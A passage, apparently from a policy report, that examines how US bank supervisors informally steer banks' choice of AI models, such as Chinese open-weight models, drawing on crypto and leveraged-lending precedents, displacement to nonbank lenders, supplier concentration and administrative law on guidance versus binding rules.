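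The inspector general was milder than either of them, concluding that the FDIC had not worked out how serious the risks from crypto-assets were, and that banks were left uncertain because the review had no timetable or clear end. The agency could therefore limit innovation without meaning to. The inspector general recommended a schedule for assessing the risks and a clearer process for giving banks feedback, and the FDIC agreed to both. In 2025 the FDIC reversed its policy and told banks they could take up permitted crypto activities without its prior approval, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

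It is hard to know how many banks gave up because of the letters. The total value of crypto-assets fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023, so some banks may have lost interest anyway. Kim and colleagues compared different kinds of lender, but nobody has compared the banks that received letters with similar banks that did not.

Banks stopped the activity even though the letters were vague about how to satisfy the FDIC. But each letter was addressed to a particular bank and was clear about which activity the FDIC wanted it to stop. A supervisor probably has less influence when firms can't tell what it wants them to avoid, but being vague about how to get approval may increase its influence, because a cautious firm will keep waiting.

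There is no public sign of a similar letter about an AI model. But if an examiner kept asking for more detail about a bank's Chinese open-weight model every few months, the bank might shelve the model without being told to.

### What financial firms report about AI

The best regular survey comes from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. They have asked firms about AI four times, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reported in October, in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, that AI adoption had reached 86%. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers' AI is now in just over half of the systems that matter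 most to firms. The choice of supplier therefore affects much more than office chatbots.

AI adoption has kept up with firms' plans or run slightly ahead of them, though the surveys did not cover exactly the same firms each time. In 2022, 58% of firms used AI or machine learning and another 14% planned to, for a total of 72%. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% used it two years later and another 10% planned to start within three years, for a total of 85%. Adoption passed 85% within two years.

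If unclear expectations were causing long delays across the industry, adoption should have fallen behind plans. But a firm with one document-search tool counts the same in these percentages as a bank with hundreds of AI systems. If a bank adopted a search tool on time but took an extra year to approve an AI agent for payments, the percentages would not show the delay. The 2026 survey found little use of AI for autonomous trading, and the headline figure does not show gaps of this kind. Fear of supervisors might explain this one, but firms also have good reason to fear losing money.

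Firms in the 2024 survey ranked data protection and privacy first among regulatory constraints, and these are mainly matters of binding law. A firm that complains about regulation in a survey may therefore be thinking of a statute with large fines rather than guidance or an examiner's question. Any survey that groups all of these as "regulation" will exaggerate the effect of informal steering.

In late 2025 the Bank of England invited regulated firms to three roundtables, one for smaller and UK-focused banks, one for the largest international banks and one for insurers. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants supported its existing approach, based on broad principles and desired outcomes, and most did not yet see a need for detailed guidance or rules on AI. Their view is almost the opposite of the complaint that vague expectations keep firms from using AI.

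The same participants described delays inside their own firms. Risk departments were cautious about AI, partly because they lacked expertise and partly because they wanted to show comprehensively that the firm had met supervisory expectations. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was necessary. Parrillo's third source of pressure, staff who favour compliance, would produce this pattern, because such staff can cause delays even when the firm has no dispute with the regulator.

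Participants also reported that contracts with AI suppliers took longer because some suppliers did not know what regulated firms needed. Several wanted the Bank of England to help the two sides agree on minimum standards. In the meantime, a supplier that already knows the requirements has an advantage, even if its model is no better. The summary does not give examples of firms that chose a different model for this reason. Some participants expected changing suppliers to become harder as firms built AI agents into their main business, so an early choice could last.

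Who asks the questions can bias the answers. The Bank of England supervises the firms that came to its roundtables, and officials from the FCA and the Treasury observed. The Bank promised not to attribute remarks in its summary, but a participant who thought its expectations were unreasonable still had to tell the Bank so in person. An industry lobby or software vendor running its own survey would have the opposite bias, because complaints about unclear regulation help the lobby's case and may help the vendor sell compliance tools.

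Firms in global surveys put more weight on ordinary business problems. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of one such survey, lists poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff as persistent obstacles. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes AI as "no longer a peripheral experiment" in the industry. Guidance is not the first obstacle that firms mention, but their answers do not rule out that it has an effect. For example, a bank may be short of skilled staff partly because it wants experts to document every model for its examiners.

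Comparable American figures are scarce. Most claims that unclear expectations have slowed American banks come from opinion articles and companies that sell advice. British answers are a poor substitute because American examiners have different powers and habits.

Even a perfectly accurate survey of delays would not show whether supervisory pressure changed which models firms chose. A bank can adopt AI on schedule and still choose a Google model over a Chinese open-weight one because of something an examiner asked. It would report that it uses AI and that regulation has not delayed its adoption.

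### How a study could measure the effect on AI models

Researchers could adapt economists' approach to studying leveraged loans. They would need monthly records of which AI models firms use, from before and after a supervisory signal such as the questions about Chinese-developed technology. They should measure use by the number of requests to each model rather than by spending, because a firm can download an open-weight model without paying for it. Cloud providers and companies whose software routes requests to different models hold some of these data.

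The researchers would then compare banks with firms that do similar work without a bank supervisor, such as nonbank lenders. If B is a model's share of requests at banks and N is its share at nonbank lenders, the estimated effect is

(B after − B before) − (N after − N before).

The subtraction removes changes that affect everyone, such as a price cut or a better competing model. Here is an example with invented numbers.

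| Share of all AI requests | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models at banks | 8% | 3% | −5 |
| Chinese open-weight models at nonbank lenders | 9% | 8% | −1 |
| American open-weight models at banks | 10% | 9% | −1 |
| American open-weight models at nonbank lenders | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Banks moved away from Chinese models by four percentage points more than nonbank lenders did. They also moved away from American open-weight models by one point more, perhaps because they had become warier of running any model themselves. Subtracting that point leaves three that the researchers could tentatively attribute to the question about China.

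The comparison could still mismeasure the effect. Nonbank lenders may also react to examiners' questions, which newspapers report, and a software supplier that drops a Chinese model will usually drop it for all its customers. Either would make the measured effect too small. The measured effect would be too large if banks had other reasons to leave Chinese models at that moment, such as a new security flaw that worried them more than it worried other lenders.

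Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using examination dates. Supervisors usually examine smaller banks every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that does not depend on which AI models the banks use. A researcher could compare banks that faced the new questions in June with similar banks that faced them in December. If the first group changed models in summer and the second in winter, newspaper stories could not easily explain the difference. Supervisors examine the largest banks all year, so this comparison would not work for them.

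Only the supervisors know both the dates and the questions, and this information is confidential, but they could do the study themselves and publish the averages. They could also ask banks to list the AI models that staff had proposed, including those that a committee rejected or staff withdrew. Without such lists, a study would miss the models that banks never adopted.

An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give several hundred compliance officers the same description of two AI models and ask which they would approve. Half of the officers, chosen at random, would also read that an examiner had recently asked the bank about foreign models. Any large difference between the groups would be an effect of the examiner's question, and the researchers could vary its wording to see whether a specific question has more effect than a general one. But the choice would be hypothetical, and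 the officers might take more risks than they would if their own bank's rating were at stake.

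## Where does the activity go when supervised firms hold back?

When a bank gives up an AI model, the work the model did may continue elsewhere. Customers can go to a less supervised lender that uses the model, or the bank can buy a product that contains it. The bank's staff can use the model without permission, and some of the work can move abroad. These are all forms of displacement, the movement of an activity away from the firms that supervisors watch most closely. The best evidence on displacement comes from mortgages and business loans, because researchers could follow the loans from one lender to another.

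### Customers who go to another lender

Most borrowers don't know which AI model processes their application, so a bank's caution about AI will drive them away only if it makes loans slower, more expensive or harder to get. Suppose a nonbank lender uses a language model to check payslips and approves mortgages in an hour, while a bank still reviewing the same model takes a week. Some of the bank's customers will switch to the nonbank lender, which will use the model to check their payslips.

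In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues studied a much larger shift. Between 2007 and 2015, lenders that take no deposits nearly doubled their share of new US mortgages. Many banking rules do not apply to these lenders, so the economists tested whether the lenders had grown faster in counties where banks were under more pressure. They measured that pressure by how much capital local banks had to rebuild, how exposed those banks were to a stricter capital rule on mortgage servicing rights, and how much they had paid to settle lawsuits over the financial crisis.

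In a county with average exposure to the lawsuits, nonbanks' market share rose by 6.5 percentage points more than in a county with none. This estimate is probably too high, because lawsuit exposure partly reflects where the biggest banks did business. When the economists also accounted for big banks' market share, the estimate fell to about 2.3 points. Using a model of the whole mortgage market, they attribute about 60% of nonbanks' growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology.

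Online lenders charged 0.10 to 0.12 percentage points more interest than banks, but borrowers still chose them, presumably because they were more convenient. A bank that falls behind on AI could therefore lose customers even if its loans are slightly cheaper.

*The Secular Decline in Interest Rates and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Sarto and Wang, 2023) offers falling interest rates as another explanation for the nonbanks' growth. Cheap deposits give banks a big advantage when rates are high but a small one when rates are low. Rates fell for two decades, so nonbanks might have gained ground without any new regulation. This could explain part of the national trend, but because rates fell everywhere at once, it cannot easily explain why nonbanks grew faster in some counties than in others.

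Taxpayers still bore risk after mortgages moved out of banks, because nonbanks made roughly three quarters of the mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. *The rise of shadow banking* (2021) describes a similar problem with loans to companies. Nonbanks took on lending when banks were short of capital, but in the 2008 crisis, borrowers were less likely to get their loans renewed if the nonbank financing them had unstable funding.

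Capital rules and lawsuits cost banks far more than an examiner's question does, so a warning about AI would probably move fewer customers than these studies found. The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending is a closer comparison, and some of that lending also moved to nonbanks.

### Operation Choke Point

Operation Choke Point was a campaign by the US Department of Justice to make banks stop serving certain lawful but controversial businesses, including gun dealers, tobacco sellers and online gambling companies. The department sent 60 subpoenas to banks and payment companies between February and August 2013. It worked from a list of "high-risk" merchants in a 2011 article that the FDIC had published to informally educate banks. Some bank executives had already read the list as a sign that the FDIC wanted them to avoid those merchants.

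Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Defunding Controversial Industries*, used confidential Federal Reserve data on loans of more than $1 million from large banks to 5,670 affected companies. Because the campaign reached some banks later than others and some not at all, they could compare companies that borrowed from targeted banks with companies of similar size in the same industry and state that did not.

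| What the economists measured | Change after the campaign reached a bank |
|---|---|
| Credit that targeted banks offered to smaller companies | Down 9.5% |
| Credit that targeted banks offered to large companies | No significant change |
| Chance that a targeted bank would drop an affected company in a given quarter | Up 4.5 points, from a baseline of 4.8% |
| Rate at which affected companies started borrowing from other banks | Up 74% |
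| Affected companies' total credit, profitability and investment | No significant change on average |

The targeted banks cut lending as the government wanted, but the affected companies borrowed elsewhere on broadly similar terms. Smaller companies had to offer collateral more often and repay sooner, and heavily indebted ones ended up with slightly less credit overall. In the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans*, Billy Xu, one of the economists who studied the campaign, compared it to turning off one tap in a row.

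The study has some gaps. The government blacked out its list of targeted banks, so the economists relied mainly on an expert report from a lawsuit that payday lenders had brought against the FDIC. They also left out payday lenders, which were one of the campaign's main targets, and businesses too small to borrow $1 million. A corner shop selling tobacco may have found it much harder to replace its bank than the firms in the study did.

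The study also cannot show what would have happened if the government had targeted every bank. Sachdeva and colleagues thought that nonbanks and foreign banks might then have made the loans. This matters for AI because examiners may ask every bank about Chinese technology. If they do, a customer or software company cannot avoid the question just by finding another bank. But a bank can ignore an examiner's question more safely than a subpoena.

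### Chinese models outside the banks

Companies without a bank supervisor already use the models examiners were asking about. In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month inquiry into Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that American companies use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track.

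Their three main examples were technology companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another writes about 250,000 summaries of support cases and calls. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China noted that the company's chief executive had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap".

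DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It thought replacing one of them could take six months because that model was part of a larger system, but that it could stop most other uses almost immediately. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own-brand Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

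The evidence for the wider economy is weaker. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year from the leading website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026). But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model many times and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of customers. Spending is no better a measure, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

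The three companies chose Chinese models mainly for price, performance and flexibility, and would probably have done so whatever bank examiners asked, so these examples don't prove that supervisors pushed the activity out of banks. They do show that a customer or supplier who leaves a cautious bank can easily find companies that use these models.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow procedure for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so the infrastructure ban could cover some uses at banks and at the nonbank lenders that compete with them. The chairmen also proposed a national effort to build cheap American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product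 and where they came from.

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere had briefed the committees, but none immediately answered Smalley's request for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies would always put lower costs ahead of security. Chinese state media had attacked the inquiry in August. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called it political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs.

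The warning about costs has some basis. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with foreign rivals or even passed them. The chairmen admitted that American developers offered no equally cheap and capable alternative. They also accepted that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Their remaining worries were mostly about how the models behave. For example, researchers had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

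Officials have few legal means of stopping private companies from downloading these models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* argues that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested pressuring companies that use Chinese AI, according to OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. That would extend informal steering to companies outside banking. But companies such as Airbnb don't have examiners who come back every year, so officials would need some other way to penalize companies that ignore their disapproval.

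### The same model inside a supplier's product

A bank could end up using a model it had decided to avoid. For example, it might ban Chinese models but let its programmers use Cursor's Composer 2, which would have looked like an American product until the independent developer identified its origin. A bank can also do this deliberately, by buying software from a company that has already chosen the model or by offering loans with an online lender whose AI assesses the applicants.

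The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives American supervisors some power over banks' suppliers. The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work that another company does for a bank. The bank's federal supervisor can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its supervisor about the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

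Congress wrote the Act long before language models existed, and its wording fits some uses of them better than others. The table applies that wording to five cases.

| How the model reaches the bank | Whom the bank's supervisor can examine |
|---|---|
| The bank rents it from the developer | The bank, and probably the developer's work for the bank |
| It is part of software that a supplier runs for the bank | The bank and the supplier's work for it; the developer's position is less clear |
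| A partner lender uses it to assess the bank's applicants | The bank and the partner's work for it, but not the partner's other lending |
| The bank downloads an open-weight model | Only the bank, because nobody is doing any work for it |
| An employee uses a personal account | Mainly the bank, which has hired nobody to do the work |

It is unclear whether the Act covers the developer in the second case, because the developer has no contract with the bank. The Act covers work that a bank "causes to be performed" by contract "or otherwise", so a supervisor could argue that it includes work by subcontractors. A large AI company might dispute this, especially if it sells the same model to thousands of other customers.

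Examining a supplier is also easier than punishing it. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, regulators can act against a bank's independent contractor only if it knowingly or recklessly took part in certain kinds of wrongdoing that caused, or were likely to cause, real harm to the bank. They could not use this power against a supplier that innocently picked a poor model. In practice, supervisors influence suppliers mostly through the banks, which can refuse to buy a product unless the supplier discloses what is in it.

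An AI bill of materials would help banks do this, but it would also make it harder for them to claim ignorance. Some banks might then drop a supplier over a model that no examiner had objected to.

### Unapproved tools and work abroad

Employees may turn to unapproved AI when the approved tools are slower or worse. A bank can block a website on its own computers, but an analyst can still photograph a document and ask a chatbot about it on a personal phone. Programmers may be able to run small open-weight models on a laptop, which creates no bill, so DoorDash's $5,000 threshold would have missed such experiments.

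Something similar happened with messaging apps. Securities firms have to keep records of their staff's business messages, but many employees discussed business in private texts and on WhatsApp. In September 2022, the SEC announced that 16 firms would pay more than $1.1 billion in penalties for failing to keep those messages. These firms were among the most closely supervised in the country, and their own managers had broken the rules. The case shows that even a legally backed ban may not change what staff do, though it doesn't show how many bankers use unapproved AI.

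Supervisory pressure on a bank to avoid an AI model can make the bank's use of AI less safe. A bank that approves a model can record the questions staff ask, keep customers' data on its own systems and switch the model off. If it bans the model and a tenth of its staff use it privately, it loses all three protections for that tenth. Offering staff a good alternative would probably do more to stop private use than repeating the ban.

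Moving work abroad is of limited use to an American bank. The Federal Reserve supervises a banking group as a whole, so examiners can ask what its London office is doing. The group would also have to comply with local law and with its own limits on sending customers' data overseas. A bank can download an open-weight model anywhere, so it gains little by opening a foreign office to run it.

Foreign competitors could gain more. If American banks avoid a cheap model that banks in Singapore or London use, international companies might move some of their business to those banks. But companies choose a bank for many reasons, including its ability to lend them large sums, and the cost of its AI would usually be a minor one.

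### Too many banks on the same few models

Steering can also cause trouble when nobody escapes it, because it may leave all the banks with the same few suppliers.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from major economies, warned that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models. It proposed that authorities track how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a firm could replace the supplier. But it thought this dependence was particularly hard to monitor, partly because there was so little data.

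A standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, shows how much steering could matter. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so it runs from near zero, with many tiny suppliers, to 10,000, with just one. Suppose three American suppliers have 40%, 25% and 15% of banks' AI use and a Chinese open-weight model has the other 20%. The index is

40² + 25² + 15² + 20² = 2,850.

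If banks drop the Chinese model and divide its share among the others in proportion to their size, the American suppliers will have 50%, 31.25% and 18.75%. The index rises to about 3,830, even though no American supplier has improved its product. These shares are invented, but most financial firms surveyed before the Mythos meeting already relied on OpenAI.

The index may understate the danger. If ten banks all rent a model from one company, a breakdown there could stop all ten, whereas a breakdown at the developer will not stop banks that run a downloaded model on their own machines. Open-weight models may therefore reduce some of the concentration risk, which the FSB acknowledged, according to A-Team Insight. But a hidden flaw in a model would still affect every bank that had downloaded it.

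A bank can also be less diversified than it looks. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, trained models and applications. A bank that uses two model suppliers as a precaution gains little protection from a cloud failure if both run on the same cloud.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Canadian regulators cited the outage as an example of the risk of many firms depending on one supplier, and put the losses at about $5.4 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. CrowdStrike's customers had bought its software to be safer, much as a bank might choose a famous AI company to satisfy its examiners.

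Supervisory pressure can also work against concentration. In August, the FSB (2026) reported its chair's call for financial firms to make sure that their critical suppliers could withstand cyberattacks and other shocks. The FSB's draft advice on AI, published in June, also asks firms to manage concentration. The draft is non-binding, but Linklaters told clients in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption in financial* that firms might treat it as a baseline. A bank could then face informal pressure both to avoid unusual suppliers and to avoid depending on the usual ones.

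### When is it worth steering only the banks?

Whether displacement defeats the purpose of steering depends on how much of the activity moves and how harmful it is in its new home. Suppose pressure makes banks give up R uses of a model, and a share d of them reappears elsewhere. Each use does harm H at a bank and harm K elsewhere. The total harm that the pressure prevents is

R × (H − dK).

Pressure reduces harm only if d, the share of uses that move elsewhere, is smaller than H/K, the harm from a use inside a bank divided by the harm from the same use outside. If a use is one and a half times as harmful outside a bank, because nobody checks it, pressure increases total harm once more than two thirds of the uses move. With 100 uses and H set at 1, pressure prevents 40 units of harm if 40% of the uses move and adds 20 if 80% move. In Operation Choke Point, d was close to 1 for the average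 company in the study, so the campaign could have reduced harm only if the new banks handled those customers more safely than the old ones.

Whether supervisory pressure works also depends on whom the supervisor wants to protect. If the aim is to protect banks and the deposit insurance fund, a risky model matters much less at a nonbank lender than at a bank, and steering banks can work even if all of the activity moves to nonbanks. But banks lend to nonbanks, as they did after the leveraged lending guidance, so they could still bear some of the losses.

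It makes little difference to borrowers whether a bank or an online lender uses a biased model. Steering only the banks could hurt borrowers if online lenders test their models less carefully. Seru (2019), who also worked on the mortgage study, argued that anyone judging a banking policy should consider its effects on banks and nonbanks together. For AI, this would mean asking nonbank lenders the same questions as banks. State supervisors can do some of this because their guide to examining AI also covers nonbank lenders.

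If the aim is to reduce the country's dependence on Chinese models, banks are too small a part of the market for their choices to matter much. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere adopted these models without needing a bank's approval, and a bank's decision to avoid Qwen doesn't affect their use of them.

The case for partial coverage is stronger in cybersecurity. A hidden flaw in a bank's payment system could do far more damage than the same flaw in a tool that summarises complaints about holiday flats, so H is much larger than K. Keeping a doubtful model out of the payment system would be worthwhile even if every other company kept using the model. If the doubts proved justified, the bank would also avoid having to replace a deeply embedded model while keeping payments running.

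## When may a US agency rely on guidance instead of a rule?

A US agency can publish guidance without consulting anyone, but it cannot use guidance to create a new legal duty. A bank supervisor could tell banks tomorrow what it thinks of an AI model, while a binding ban would normally take months of public procedure. Courts sometimes have to decide whether an agency has issued guidance or a binding rule, though they often decline to hear the case. Bank supervisors also limited their own powers in regulations from 2021 and 2026, which give banks extra protection.

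### The duty to consult and its exemption

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must publish a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before making a binding rule. It must let the public comment and then explain its final decision. The rule usually cannot take effect for at least 30 days. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection or had no good reason for its choice.

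The Act exempts interpretive rules, which explain what existing law already means, and general statements of policy, which describe how an agency plans to use a power it already has. Suppose a law requires banks to keep customers' data secure. If a regulator says that pasting account numbers into a public chatbot breaches that law, it is interpreting the law. If it announces that examiners will prioritize chatbots next year, it is stating a policy. If it forbids banks to use any chatbot developed abroad, it is creating a new duty and must take public comments first.

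Agencies can change guidance as easily as they issue it. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency may reverse an interpretation without taking comments. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts matters relating to public contracts from its notice-and-comment requirements, although separate purchasing laws have their own procedures.

### When courts treat guidance as a rule

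Calling a binding document "guidance" does not free an agency from the duty to consult. If the agency says it is interpreting a law, courts ask whether it could have enforced the same requirement without the document. If it says it is stating a policy, courts ask whether its staff and the public are really free to act differently. Courts look at the document's wording and at how the agency uses it.

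The agency lost in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). Factories and power plants need air pollution permits, which state agencies mostly issue. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a document telling the states to check whether each permit required enough monitoring and to add more if it did not, even where the existing regulation did not call for it. The document ended with a disclaimer that it was only guidance, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed as boilerplate. EPA officials treated the document as binding, and the states had reason to think that EPA would reject permits that ignored it. The court threw out the whole document because EPA had not taken comments.

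The same court sided with EPA in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014). EPA had recommended limits on the salts that Appalachian coal mines release into streams, and mining companies complained that the recommendations were binding in practice. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the court, gave the most weight to a document's actual legal effect. He accepted that companies might feel pressure to meet the limits, but a state could legally ignore the recommendations and issue a permit anyway. A company refused a permit could go to court then.

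The practical pressure that Parrillo found in his interviews is not a legal effect, so a bank could follow a guidance document in full out of fear and still fail to show that the document was a rule. The bank would have a better case if examiners had applied the document mechanically, but the evidence would be in other banks' confidential examination reports.

Some courts are more willing than others to hear challenges to guidance. In *Texas v. EEOC* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, allowed a challenge to federal guidance on how employers use criminal records. The agency had no power to make binding rules on the subject, but the court allowed the challenge because it thought the guidance bound the agency's staff and showed employers how to avoid liability. A bank in Dallas might therefore get a hearing when a bank in Washington would not.

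### Why most guidance escapes review

Courts can normally review only final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, to keep more water in two reservoirs in Oregon and California to protect endangered fish. Ranchers and irrigation districts, who would get less water, sued. The government argued that the Service had only given advice. The Supreme Court disagreed, because following the advice protected the Bureau from penalties if its operations harmed the fish, while ignoring it was legally risky.

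Most guidance meets the first half of the definition but not the second. Suppose a supervisor publishes a final paper advising banks to be wary of open-weight models, and a bank cancels a project in response. The bank has lost money, but it had no legal duty to cancel. If it sued, a court would probably tell it to wait until the supervisor takes action against it. A bank that follows the guidance never reaches that stage, so the guidance that is most effective at informally steering banks may be the least likely to be reviewed in court.

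Waiting for an enforcement action is especially unattractive for banks because federal banking law stops courts from interfering with most enforcement proceedings while they are under way. A bank usually has to go through the agency's own process before it can reach an appeals court. But acting informally does not always protect an agency from court review. A court ruled that Hegseth's post about Anthropic was final agency action.

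### Review by Congress

The Congressional Review Act of 1996, under which the GAO classed SR 11-7 as a rule, is easier to apply to guidance. A new rule cannot take effect until the agency has sent it to Congress. The Senate needs only a simple majority to pass a resolution cancelling the rule, but the president can veto the resolution. If a rule is cancelled, the agency may not reissue substantially the same rule unless a new law allows it.

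Guidance under the Administrative Procedure Act can also be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which covers most general statements of policy. The GAO concluded in October 2017 that the leveraged lending guidance was both, after Senator Pat Toomey asked for its opinion. The agencies had issued the guidance in 2013 without sending it to Congress.

Neither the GAO's opinion nor Congress cancelled the leveraged lending guidance, but the OCC and the FDIC withdrew from it in December 2025. Congress did cancel a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans in May 2018, after a similar GAO opinion. Most courts refuse to enforce the duty to send rules to Congress, so an agency that skips this step mainly risks a political fight.

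### What bank regulators promised in 2021

In 2021 the bank regulators turned an earlier policy statement on guidance into regulations. They promised not to criticise a bank for departing from guidance, and said they intended to limit their use of numerical thresholds and other "bright lines" in it. If they did use a number, they would make clear that it was only an example. The leveraged lending figure of six times earnings is the obvious kind of number they meant.

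The agencies still let examiners refer to guidance when explaining what safe conduct looks like. An examiner cannot write that a bank "violated" the third-party risk guidance by failing to test an AI supplier, but can write that the failure was imprudent and mention the guidance as an example of what prudent banks do, although the bank may find it hard to see the difference.

Banking trade associations had asked the regulators to go further and limit examiners' formal criticism to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices, but the regulators refused. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC granted much of that request.

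### Guidelines that regulators can enforce

Bank law also has "guidelines", which sound like guidance but have legal force. Congress created them in Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1831p-1), which requires regulators to set safety and soundness standards, by either regulation or guideline, on subjects such as internal controls, information systems and lending.

If a bank falls short of a guideline, its regulator may demand a plan for fixing the problem, whereas it must demand one if the standard is in a regulation. If the bank submits no acceptable plan or does not carry it out, the regulator must order it to correct the problem and can restrict its growth until it does. A bank that disobeys the order can face fines.

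| | Guidance | Section 39 guideline | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | April 2026 text on quantitative models | Information security standards | Regulation W |
| Can a regulator demand a plan because a bank departed from it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is departing from it a violation of law? | No | No | Yes |

The guidelines on information security already affect AI suppliers. A bank must take care in choosing companies that handle its customers' information, require them by contract to protect it, and monitor them where the risk justifies it. A regulator worried that an AI company mishandles customers' data could therefore start with these guidelines, which are enforceable, and would not need new guidance about AI.

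The OCC and the FDIC have slightly weakened the guidelines in examinations. They said in the Federal Register that failing to conform to a guideline is not a violation of law, so it cannot by itself justify a matter requiring attention (MRA). The agencies can still demand a plan under Section 39.

### Acting without any guidance

Supervisors can also act against a bank without relying on guidance, guidelines or a specific rule. Congress banned unsafe or unsound practices by statute, and the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that agencies may develop policy case by case. If a bank let an untested AI agent approve large loans, its supervisor could argue directly that this was unsafe.

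For decades, courts often used a definition of an unsafe practice that John Horne, a savings bank regulator, gave Congress in 1966. It covered any practice that departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and could lead to abnormal risk, loss or damage. Under the August 2026 rule, a practice is unsafe only if it is "likely" to cause material harm to the bank's finances or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, or if it has already materially harmed the bank. The agencies declined to put a percentage on "likely" but wrote that a merely possible harm is not enough.

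The narrower definition covers banks but not individuals. The OCC and the FDIC had planned to include directors and employees, but changed their minds because one person can rarely do material harm to a huge bank. Under that plan, a careless loan officer might have escaped punishment at a large bank and repeated the mistake at a small one. Individuals remain subject to the older standards, so a bank's executives still have a personal reason for caution.

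The agencies trace MRAs to a different power, their general authority to inspect banks, and point out that the OCC's instructions to examiners already mentioned "matters requiring attention" in 1951. Failing to correct the problem described in an MRA is not automatically an unsafe practice, so the agency would still have to prove its case under Section 8 to punish the bank.

### The limits of 2025 and 2026

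By early December 2026 the new limits on supervisors stood as follows.

| Limit | Legal form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OCC and FDIC limits on MRAs and unsafe-practice cases | Binding rule | In force since November 2, 2026 |
| OCC and FDIC ban on using reputation risk | Binding rule | In force since June 9, 2026 |
| Federal Reserve limits on MRAs and unsafe-practice cases | Instructions to staff | First issued in October 2025; current version dated September 24, 2026 |
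| Federal Reserve ban on using reputation risk | Policy since June 2025 | Binding version proposed in February 2026; comments due by April 27 |

The Federal Reserve uses stricter-sounding words than the other agencies. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told staff to issue an MRA over safety and soundness only if a problem had significantly harmed a bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to them. An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires abnormal harm or "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant. The vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions. The Federal Reserve's September version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), has since replaced that one. A new vice chair could quickly rewrite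 these instructions.

The FDIC is also reviewing its outstanding findings and will either relabel them as MRAs or close them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). A bank that put off an AI project because of an old finding might be able to go ahead if the FDIC closes that finding.

The OCC and FDIC rule still leaves examiners several ways to influence a bank. If a bank breaks a banking law, they can issue an MRA without showing financial harm, though the agencies intend this only for substantive violations, such as those that are repeated or hurt customers. An AI model that illegally discriminates against borrowers could lead to an MRA at a bank with up to $10 billion in assets. At larger banks, the agencies will not issue MRAs over federal consumer finance law, which is mainly the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's responsibility.

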